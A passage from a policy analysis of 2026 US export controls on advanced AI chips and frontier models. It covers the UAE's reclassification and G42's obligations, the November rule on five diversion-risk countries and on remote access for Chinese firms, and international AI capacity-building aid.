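Allies have had access to Mythos, but often later and to an older version. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September 2026, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, reportedly did not receive 5.1 either. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector, through an Amazon cloud service built for government work.

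The practice extends beyond Anthropic. On the day of the June exemption, a second American developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

Anthropic has explained some of its choices. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, and it required each to meet its security standards, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. American public bodies now apply through its Cyber Verification Program. These tests are for organisations, and the scale test favours global software companies and large countries over countries like Latvia, which has fewer than two million people.

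In June, officials or the press named thirteen countries as new recipients of Mythos Preview. Eleven had been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, and the other two were Switzerland and India. Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's computers, was not among the thirteen. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department appears to have published conditions that Costa Rica or any other foreign government could meet to get access.

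## The reclassification of the United Arab Emirates

The United States has shifted from suspecting the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to favouring it faster than it has with any other state in this field. Until July 2026, BIS listed the UAE in D:3 and D:4, the country groups for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. It is now in A:5 with Japan and Germany. Most Emirati companies still need a licence for advanced AI chips, however, because BIS lifted that requirement only for the government and for companies it approved by name.

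### Why Washington distrusted the UAE

The UAE's place in D:4 began to matter for AI in November 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to more destinations, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS had seen Chinese companies use third countries to get restricted items.

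The UAE is a busy trading hub, which makes it easy to re-export goods. American officials also worried about G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had been associated with DarkMatter, a cybersecurity firm that American investigators linked to surveillance. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to assess whether it could trust Tahnoon, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The officer became a go-between for the two governments.

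The UAE can afford any customs service it wants, so it could not have convincingly blamed leaks on poverty. The doubt was whether its leaders would give up profitable business with China.

### What G42 gave up

In AI, the UAE has largely moved away from Chinese technology and investments. G42 strengthened its compliance rules and in 2024 disposed of its Huawei equipment and its ByteDance stake, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that year and took a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese.

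In 2024, BIS also opened a new route for data centres in the region to buy AI chips. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, an operator could become an approved buyer if it disclosed its current and potential customers, reported regularly and let American officials inspect the site. BIS would limit the quantity of chips, and the host government might also have to give assurances.

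The break with China did not extend much beyond AI. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that Emirati officials said they were "decoupling" from China in AI but trying to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States. Some military contact also continued. Domino Theory notes that in December 2025 the Chinese air force announced it would join an exercise in the UAE.

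### Chips and investment

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE committed to making "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, and it has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall. BIS's July 2026 announcement says that the UAE "reaffirmed" the matching commitment, but gives no ratio, timetable or penalty for falling short.

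The first large approval came on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). At CSIS's conversion rate, G42's allowance equals about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for the whole country.

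In February 2026, three months after the approval, G42 announced "its intent to develop and implement" a framework for securing American chips, as The National (2026) reported. By late March the State Department was acknowledging G42's "already operational Regulated Technology Environment" and promising continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 may well have had good security before it announced any, but an outsider would have seen the approval before any plan for protecting the chips.

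Matching investment addresses a different concern, that computing power will leave the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the sales partly because American developers were already short of chips. Emirati money only partly addresses this objection, because it can pay for a data centre in Texas but does not increase the number of chips Nvidia can supply.

A better argument for the investment condition is that Emirati assets in the United States give Washington something to freeze if chips reach China. Downs and colleagues thought demanding agreements need larger possible penalties. But the investment also protects the UAE. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points out that the UAE is a big investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that Microsoft and the American fund Silver Lake own shares in G42. Cutting off G42 would now hurt American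 companies with influence in Washington, which makes the threat less believable.

### The July 2026 rule

The war with Iran led to the larger change. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Emirati officials then asked the White House for a better classification. They cited India, whose trade privileges improved after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016. The UAE had held the same title since 2024.

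BIS put the new rule into effect on 10 July 2026 and published it in the Federal Register four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. This would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it. For the most powerful chips, it did so by enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it did not enforce for other A:5 countries.

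Approved recipients are exempt, and some can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which lets buyers in A:5 countries receive certain military goods, satellites and industrial technology without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
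| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence, with favourable review | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

The rule puts no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may buy. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 can't pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati firm. But the purchaser and any intermediary don't have to be listed, which is a weak point in a country whose trading companies attract smugglers.

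Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) note in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that approval also means listed companies will have to make fewer mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in American businesses.

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They are to consider American security and foreign policy, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record". BIS must tell the company within five days of the decision. This gives companies more of a way to improve their status than the Diffusion Rule gave governments. But a law firm writing in the National Law Review calls the process "undefined", because BIS has not explained what a request should contain.

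### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 have 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to "become U.S. companies". If they do not, they must apply for an advisory opinion like everyone else or lose their exemption.

BIS did not define the phrase. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. The phrase could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares to American investors, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In its statement to EnterpriseAM, the company stressed its existing American ties and declined to comment further on the clause.

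Registration alone would do little for security, since the same people would run the same buildings. Selling control to Americans could do more, because American owners would have their own reasons to fear American prosecutors. But the sale would damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets a government rent computing power from G42 and keep legal control of its data. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch".

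The November 2026 rule made missing the deadline less serious. It ended the worldwide requirement, so BIS named the UAE in the replacement. Approved recipients kept their exemption. For everyone else in the UAE, BIS now presumes it will approve a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If G42 misses the deadline and BIS applies this policy to it, G42 would face paperwork and a delay that can last months, but would probably still get its chips.

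The same rule restricts G42 from renting its chips' computing power to companies from D:5 countries. This control applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that it covers access through intermediaries, and that a data centre which later changes its customers may need permission for chips it already has. Being on the Emirati list does not exempt a company from the control. The July rule did not mention remote access, so this is probably the most useful published safeguard on G42's chips, though BIS wrote it to apply worldwide.

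### The evidence of better controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the upgrade by citing the military partnership and the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology. The partnership is well documented, but it is evidence of loyalty rather than security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. The war also made data centres harder to secure. Several in the Gulf came under attack during the fighting, according to World Journal's *川普放寬阿聯AI晶片出口管制 國安鷹派憂中國走後門*, a Chinese-language report.

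When it discussed the commitment on diversion in the rule, BIS called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and mentioned that it keeps an export control officer there who works with the Emirati authorities. It gave no figures for shipments checked, goods seized or smugglers prosecuted, and it published no audit of G42 with the rule. In an August letter released by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), members of the House of Representatives complained that the department had given no "justification or evidence" that the risk had fallen.

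Some of the department's staff apparently thought it had not. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites three former officials and two other people who said the administration had ignored career staff. According to Mail.ru's *Решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*, a Russian summary of the Politico report, the staff had advised in 2025 against loosening the controls, arguing that G42 relied on insecure systems that outsiders could reach and still used Huawei equipment and services.

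That contradicts the account that G42 removed its Huawei equipment in 2024. The staff may have been describing leftover equipment or relying on old information, and anonymous officials who lost an internal argument are not neutral sources. A published inspection would settle the matter. Governments have reasons to keep such inspections secret, and the CIA would not have published its view of Tahnoon. But without published findings, another government hoping for the same treatment cannot tell which Emirati reforms influenced the decision, if any did.

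The reclassification is also open to a worse explanation. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Under Secretary Kessler told Congress he had not discussed Emirati chips with the family or the company.

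The payment does not prove influence. The UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, which had agreed to some access under strict conditions. The war also gave Washington an obvious motive unrelated to the payment. Still, if BIS had published good evidence about Emirati controls, the payment would matter much less to the argument.

Other critics think the United States made a poor bargain. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what Washington got in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, argue that Washington gave away all its leverage. That is slightly overstated, since G42 still has a deadline to meet, but it is closer to the truth for the Emirati government, whose exemption has no expiry date.

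### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia started from much the same position and had also given Washington assurances about its chips, but it did not get the July upgrade. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the UAE's status.

The UAE's advantage over Saudi Arabia in access to chips is now fairly small. Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, so exporters need a licence, but BIS presumes approval for D:4 countries as well. Humain has to wait for its permits, but it has not been told to become an American company. The UAE has a larger advantage in military goods and satellites. BIS published no comparison of the two countries' export controls. In explaining why it promoted the UAE, it stressed the country's defence partnership and its part in the war.

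### Approving companies inside a state

Approving companies by name lets BIS allow exports to Microsoft's data centre in Abu Dhabi without trusting every trading company in Dubai. G42's break with Huawei also suggests that the threat of losing approval can change a company's behaviour. The 2024 route for Middle Eastern data centres required companies to accept conditions that included inspections and disclosure of their customers. The July rule has no equivalent list of security conditions for the companies it names.

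The method depends on separating the company from the state around it, which is easy enough for Microsoft but much harder for G42, because its chairman, Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If he wanted to do Beijing a favour, G42's compliance staff would have to refuse their own chairman to stop it. However BIS defines "U.S. companies", the risk of diversion depends on whether Tahnoon could still order such a favour.

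## Five countries listed for diversion risk

In November 2026 BIS listed Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from the rule. BIS was concerned about what happens to chips after they arrive, and did not accuse any of the five governments of seeking dangerous AI. Since 19 November, most buyers in these countries have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips.

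For more than two years before the new licence rule, companies in these countries could fill their data centres with advanced American chips without a licence, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how the four Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of these chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China. Many others stayed in the four countries, and Chinese companies rented them over the internet. BIS used the new licence rule to counter smuggling and a separate worldwide limit to counter renting.

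### The licence

BIS reviews license applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it considers American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement. The last two criteria roughly measure whether a country is able and willing to prevent diversion, so they come closer to separating unable from unwilling states than anything else in American chip policy. But BIS is more likely to refuse an application if the country falls short on either one, whichever it is.

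The review policies that A&O Shearman sets out put the five in an odd position:

| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Poland | Not normally | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| The five listed countries | Yes, unless the recipient is American-owned | Case by case |
| China, for chips like the H200 | Yes | Case by case, with many conditions |
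| China, for faster chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |

Under the written rules, a Singaporean university has a weaker claim to a chip than a Saudi one. BIS may approve nearly every Singaporean application, but no approval figures exist yet.

The exemption for American-owned recipients covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large data centres in the region. The supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, and the type and number of chips.

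The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) notes that an earlier press report also listed Norway and South Africa, which are not in the final rule. BIS has not published steps for leaving the list. A government can use the review criteria to improve its controls, which would help its companies' applications but might not end their need to apply.

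Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and people involved in evasion could temporarily lose access to American exports or be added to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of buyers whose licence applications it will probably refuse. How the department decides which countries "tolerate" evasion matters a great deal, because import restrictions would hurt a government that is unable to detect smuggling just as much as one that knows about it and is unwilling to stop it.

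### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

The other half of the rule applies everywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. At the H100's rating of about 15,830,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, which together draw about a megawatt. The limit for Nvidia's newer B200 is 333 chips.

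The limit is low enough to obstruct the training of large models. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

A Chinese developer that stayed within the limit would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Treasury currently bars American investment. Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years.

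BIS counts all of a data centre's customers from D:5 countries and Macau together, so an operator cannot rent 700 chips to each of five Chinese companies. It also combines the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that work as a single pool. A developer could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This arrangement would be awkward for training, in which chips constantly exchange results, but suitable for answering users' questions.

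Both controls can apply to the same order. Suppose an operator in the Malaysian state of Johor wants 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 900 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The seller needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because 900 is above the rental limit. If the operator cuts the developer's share to 700 and has no other Chinese customers, only the first reason applies. If it later raises the share back to 900, the operator itself must get permission, even though it already owns the chips. Microsoft could build the same data centre without a licence for shipping to Malaysia, but WilmerHale finds no exception for American operators in the rental limit, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent out the 900 chips.

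The seller must also collect the data centre's own checks on its tenants, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Private companies therefore do much of the work that a capable export-control office would do. A Thai data centre can qualify by keeping good records even if the Thai government does not know who rents the centre's chips.

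BIS exempts computing power that a customer uses only to rank or recommend products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. Under this exemption, ByteDance could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose which videos TikTok shows people, but not to generate new videos. The distinction is sensible, but the same chip can do both jobs, and an inspector who sees only the hardware could not tell which one it is doing.

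Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case too, so the rule does not ban the business outright.

### Whether renting was ever allowed

Customers who rented computing power and the companies that provided it had good reason to think they were acting legally. BIS had advised that providing computing power was outside its regulations, and WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the House's remote-access bill, which has not become law. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Commerce Department's own lawyers once concluded it lacked the authority to regulate remote access.

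BIS now argues that some renting has been illegal since 2023. Its rules already required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, which it interprets to include chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. On this interpretation, a data centre that rented 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer would have broken the rules, even though 600 is below the new limit. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves.

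The wording of the 2023 rule allows this reading, and a Chinese tenant that fills most of a building does look like the building's real customer. But an operator in Johor who read BIS's guidance on cloud services in 2024 would probably have thought the lease was safe to sign. Chayes and Chayes listed ambiguous rules among the legitimate excuses for a breach, and this is one of the best examples. Malaysia and Thailand have a similar defence, since allowing a business that the American regulator had described as outside its rules hardly counts as tolerating evasion.

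### Smuggling and renting

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is about a sixth of the 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for China in the six months to May 2026.

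China probably gets more computing power from rented foreign data centres than from smuggled chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that it would get more than four times as much from renting. If that is right, the worldwide limit on renting will restrict China more than the five-country licence will.

In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. This pattern partly reflects where investigators look, but the region's large imports and proximity to China probably also contribute.

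The clearest example of renting comes from Thailand. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers there. Kimi K3 is the open-weight model that completed the government testers' simulated network attack. A Chinese company could therefore build a model with real hacking ability on American chips without moving any servers into China. But this does not show that Thai officials knew what Moonshot was training. Even if they did, they had no obvious American rule to apply before November.

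Smuggling can also start in the United States. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a California company that makes AI servers, in a chip-smuggling case. Like the case of the West German suppliers to Iraq, this is weak evidence that the government was unable or unwilling to control its exports.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

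The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government calls the accusation groundless. BIS released the rule within days, although officials had considered regulating remote access long before the scandal. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale takes that statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

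On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with five related companies and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the deal who said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, and had taken a claim on some of their assets as security. The person called such prepayments common in the industry. The Straits Times reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that it found records of one such claim, dated June 2024, and that Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

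Alibaba could be right about this and still have used chips it could not lawfully buy, because it could have rented them in Malaysia without anyone smuggling them. The prepayment is therefore better evidence of renting than of smuggling. It also suggests that Chinese money helped pay for data centres in the region, although the source did not say how much of it Megaspeed received.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened an investigation that covered Megaspeed, 21 months before the United States blacklisted the company. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded that the Commerce Department explain the delay. If slow action against a suspected smuggler is a sign that a government is unwilling to act, this case is stronger evidence against the United States than against Singapore.

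### Whether the five have weaker controls

One way to check the list is to compare the five countries with those BIS left off. The Institute for Science and International Security scores about 200 countries and territories on their controls over trade in sensitive goods in its Peddling Peril Index. The scores cover treaty commitments, laws, the ability to monitor trade, controls on the financing of weapons programmes, and enforcement.

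Weak controls by this measure cannot fully explain the list. Singapore has had a strategic goods law for more than twenty years and has a customs service able to enforce it. Many poor countries have no comparable law, yet buyers there can still import AI chips without a licence. Brazil is on the list even though it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, two groups of exporting states that coordinate their controls. The other four listed countries belong to neither.

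The amount of computing power that passes through the five countries explains the list better than the quality of their controls does. Suppose one country imports 100,000 chips and loses 2 per cent to smugglers, while another imports 500 and loses half. The first loses 2,000 chips and the second 250. An agency trying to keep chips out of China would worry more about the first, even though an index of control quality would rank it higher.

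Fedasiuk's explanation of the list fits this account. He describes Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as hubs for computing power that was bound for China or that Chinese laboratories rented. He calls Brazil the outlier and says he does not follow it closely, but suggests that BIS worried about Brazil's growing data centres and its looser rules on disclosing who controls a company. The disclosure rules do concern the quality of Brazil's institutions, and they matter because an exporter has to trace the owners of every tenant. The public case against Indonesia's government is even weaker.

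The index is also limited for AI because it mainly covers goods that cross a border, such as parts for centrifuges and missiles. A country could receive full marks for its customs inspections while a developer in Shanghai rented ten thousand chips located in that country.

BIS appears to have listed countries largely because of traffic, but it reviews their applications partly on the quality of their controls. Singapore could have the best export-control office in Asia and still be listed because it is a busy port with many Nvidia customers. Its government would benefit fully from good controls only if there were a working procedure for removing countries from the list.

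### Singapore

Singapore initially draws suspicion because Nvidia has booked 22 per cent of its worldwide chip revenue there, while only about 1 per cent of the chips are used in the country. In Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country because suppliers ship them directly to their final destinations. A multinational company may simply handle its invoices in Singapore.

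This explanation is credible, and the gap by itself is poor evidence of smuggling, though it makes smuggling easier to hide. An inspector in Singapore cannot examine servers shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, and the invoice may include little about who uses them.

Singapore seems able to control what happens on its own territory. Wong said the government knows exactly how advanced chips are deployed in its data centres. In February 2025 it investigated possible false declarations about server purchases, and it later barred Alice Huang from re-entering the country. In June 2025 it helped American officials inspect Megaspeed's equipment on site. This did not prevent the scandal, but a government that wanted to protect the company would hardly have allowed the inspection.

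Wong has said openly that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but acts against companies that use Singapore to get around them or that break its own laws. The police can therefore investigate a trader who lies to a supplier about where servers are going, but a trader who declares everything truthfully may be harder to prosecute if only American law forbids the sale. Singapore could close this gap by adopting the American restrictions as its own, but it has chosen not to.

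That choice does not make Singapore an unwilling state in the most important sense here, because it has made no promise to apply American law and it cooperates when American officials ask. The day after BIS released the rule, Under Secretary Kessler met Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo. The ministry's statement said both acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" and agreed to work out arrangements for trusted Singaporean users to keep their access. If BIS applies its own criteria fairly, Singapore should receive most of the licences its companies request.

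### Malaysia

Malaysia is harder to classify. It has had a Strategic Trade Act since 2010, and in July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export, tranship or move American AI chips through the country. On paper this goes further than Singapore's approach, because Malaysia now has its own rule for these chips. Officials could still find the rule hard to enforce in an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021.

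Much of that investment depends on foreign tenants. ByteDance alone was expected to lease about 18 per cent of the data-centre capacity that CSIS projected for Malaysia in 2027. Like the states whose fleets overfished, Malaysia has an incentive to carry on. It would lose money and jobs by turning away Chinese tenants, while most of the security benefit would go to the United States.

Malaysia's recent conduct suggests it is willing to cooperate. Shortly before the American rule appeared, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Electricity use is a good check on a chip count, because 758 running H100s are hard to hide on a power bill. But it does not show who is renting the chips, and renting is the larger problem. After the rule came out, Johari said data-centre operators should comply with it. This puts the duty on companies,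 whereas Wong offered his government's help with inspections.

Malaysia seems capable of more supervision than it used to carry out, and the disclosure rule will show fairly quickly whether it is willing. Suppose the records show a data centre with 5,000 chips and a handful of small local customers. A willing government would send an inspector. If the government did nothing, Washington would have a stronger case that Malaysia tolerates evasion than any it has published so far. If the government tried but its staff could not trace the tenants' owners, the better response would be training and access to company records.

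BIS announced the rule without offering money, staff or training, and BIS (2026) presents it entirely as a way to prevent circumvention. This lack of help hardly matters for Singapore, which already has capable inspectors. It matters more for a country with a weaker export-control office, where that weakness will make licences harder for companies to get. Refusals may persuade such a government to improve its office, but it will still need money for inspectors.

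### The advantage for American cloud companies

The most persuasive complaint about the rule is that it favours American companies. A Thai telecoms firm, a Singaporean research institute and an Indonesian government project all need a licence to own advanced chips, while Amazon can install the same chips nearby if its supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Hendrichs expects companies with Chinese links to face months of delay on new projects, and says lenders will wait until an operator knows when its chips will arrive. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected.

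The obvious way to avoid the delay is therefore to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That may work well for a hospital, but it leaves a government that wants its own computing power dependent on a supplier, as European politicians worried they were when Anthropic switched off its models in June.

Supporters of the exemption can answer that BIS has more control over an American parent company. American courts can easily reach its staff and assets, and the limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to it. But an American headquarters does not guarantee good conduct. BIS's *News and Updates* records a penalty of about $252 million in February 2026 against Applied Materials, a California company that had sent chipmaking equipment through its Korean subsidiary to a blacklisted Chinese buyer. The fine was the largest the law allowed, which supports the argument about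 control. But in June BIS also fined the German company Bosch $36 million over sales to Huawei. If BIS can punish a German company, it could exempt operators of any nationality that accepted inspections and kept records of their tenants.

American companies have another advantage at home. National Law Review points out that the text of the new limit does not cover chips in the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese developer could still rent several thousand H100s in Virginia, where American authorities could monitor them more easily, but a Malaysian data centre would need a licence to offer the same service.

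### Whether the rule forces countries to choose

Critics can also argue that the rule makes Southeast Asian countries choose between the United States and China. The review criteria reward cooperation with BIS, and some of the listed countries have joined an AI body that China founded. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*, China's Commerce Ministry warned that the restrictions could disrupt global semiconductor supply chains and suggested that Beijing might retaliate. A country that cooperates closely with Washington could therefore face consequences from China.

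The United States replies that the rule targets particular transactions and leaves ordinary trade alone. BIS says it wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, defends the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Data centres can still serve Chinese customers below the limit and can apply for a licence to exceed it.

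That reply works fairly well for companies. An operator loses some freedom to combine the newest American chips with large Chinese tenants, but it can keep smaller amounts of both businesses. The reply works less well for governments because of the threatened import restrictions. A minister in Kuala Lumpur who does not know what counts as tolerating evasion may discourage even lawful Chinese customers to be safe. The Commerce Department could reduce that pressure by defining "tolerating evasion" before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027, for instance as a government's failure to investigate after BIS has given it specific evidence.

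## Assistance from the United Nations, China and the United States

BIS offered the five countries on its diversion list no money or training to improve their controls. Three of them, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, had already joined a Chinese-led organisation that promises developing countries help with AI. The United Nations wants to raise $3 billion for similar help, and the United States has a programme to subsidise sales of American AI systems abroad.

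All three sponsors provide both help with using AI and help with governing it. Help with using AI pays for chips, cloud computing and courses for programmers. Help with governing it pays for regulators, for testing a model before a ministry relies on it, and for incident response, which means containing the damage when a system fails or someone attacks it. A state that cannot stop chips from being diverted mostly needs help with governing AI, but it is more likely to get help with using it, because that is what companies can sell.

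### How sponsors measure need

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. In tier 1, universities own some computers, and hospitals or schools run pilot projects. Tier 2 countries have national data centres and some start-ups, and tier 3 countries use AI widely across the economy. Tier 4 countries develop their own large models.

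According to the same report, 59 per cent of UN members (about 114 countries) had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84 per cent. But a strategy is weak evidence of capacity, because many governments with one have not worked out how to implement it, and a country can run a good customs service without one.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, is more finely graded, scoring 174 economies from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Advanced economies averaged about 0.68 and low-income countries about 0.32. The regulation score would interest a non-proliferation official most, because it reflects whether a country's laws can adapt to digital business and whether its government can enforce them.

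Singapore had the highest overall score, about 0.80, and two years later BIS put it on the diversion list. Both judgements can be right, because the index measures how well a country can adopt AI, and a country that adopts it well will import many chips, some of which smugglers may target.

Neither measure includes a government's conduct. None of the UN's five descriptions covers whether a government has resold restricted chips or used AI to attack a neighbour, so Iran's tier would depend on its computers and universities, just as Ghana's would. This is reasonable in a measure of need, since patients in a badly governed country need hospitals too. But a donor that relied on it alone could not tell an unwilling state from an unable one. The American D:5 list has the opposite defect, because it does not measure what a country lacks.

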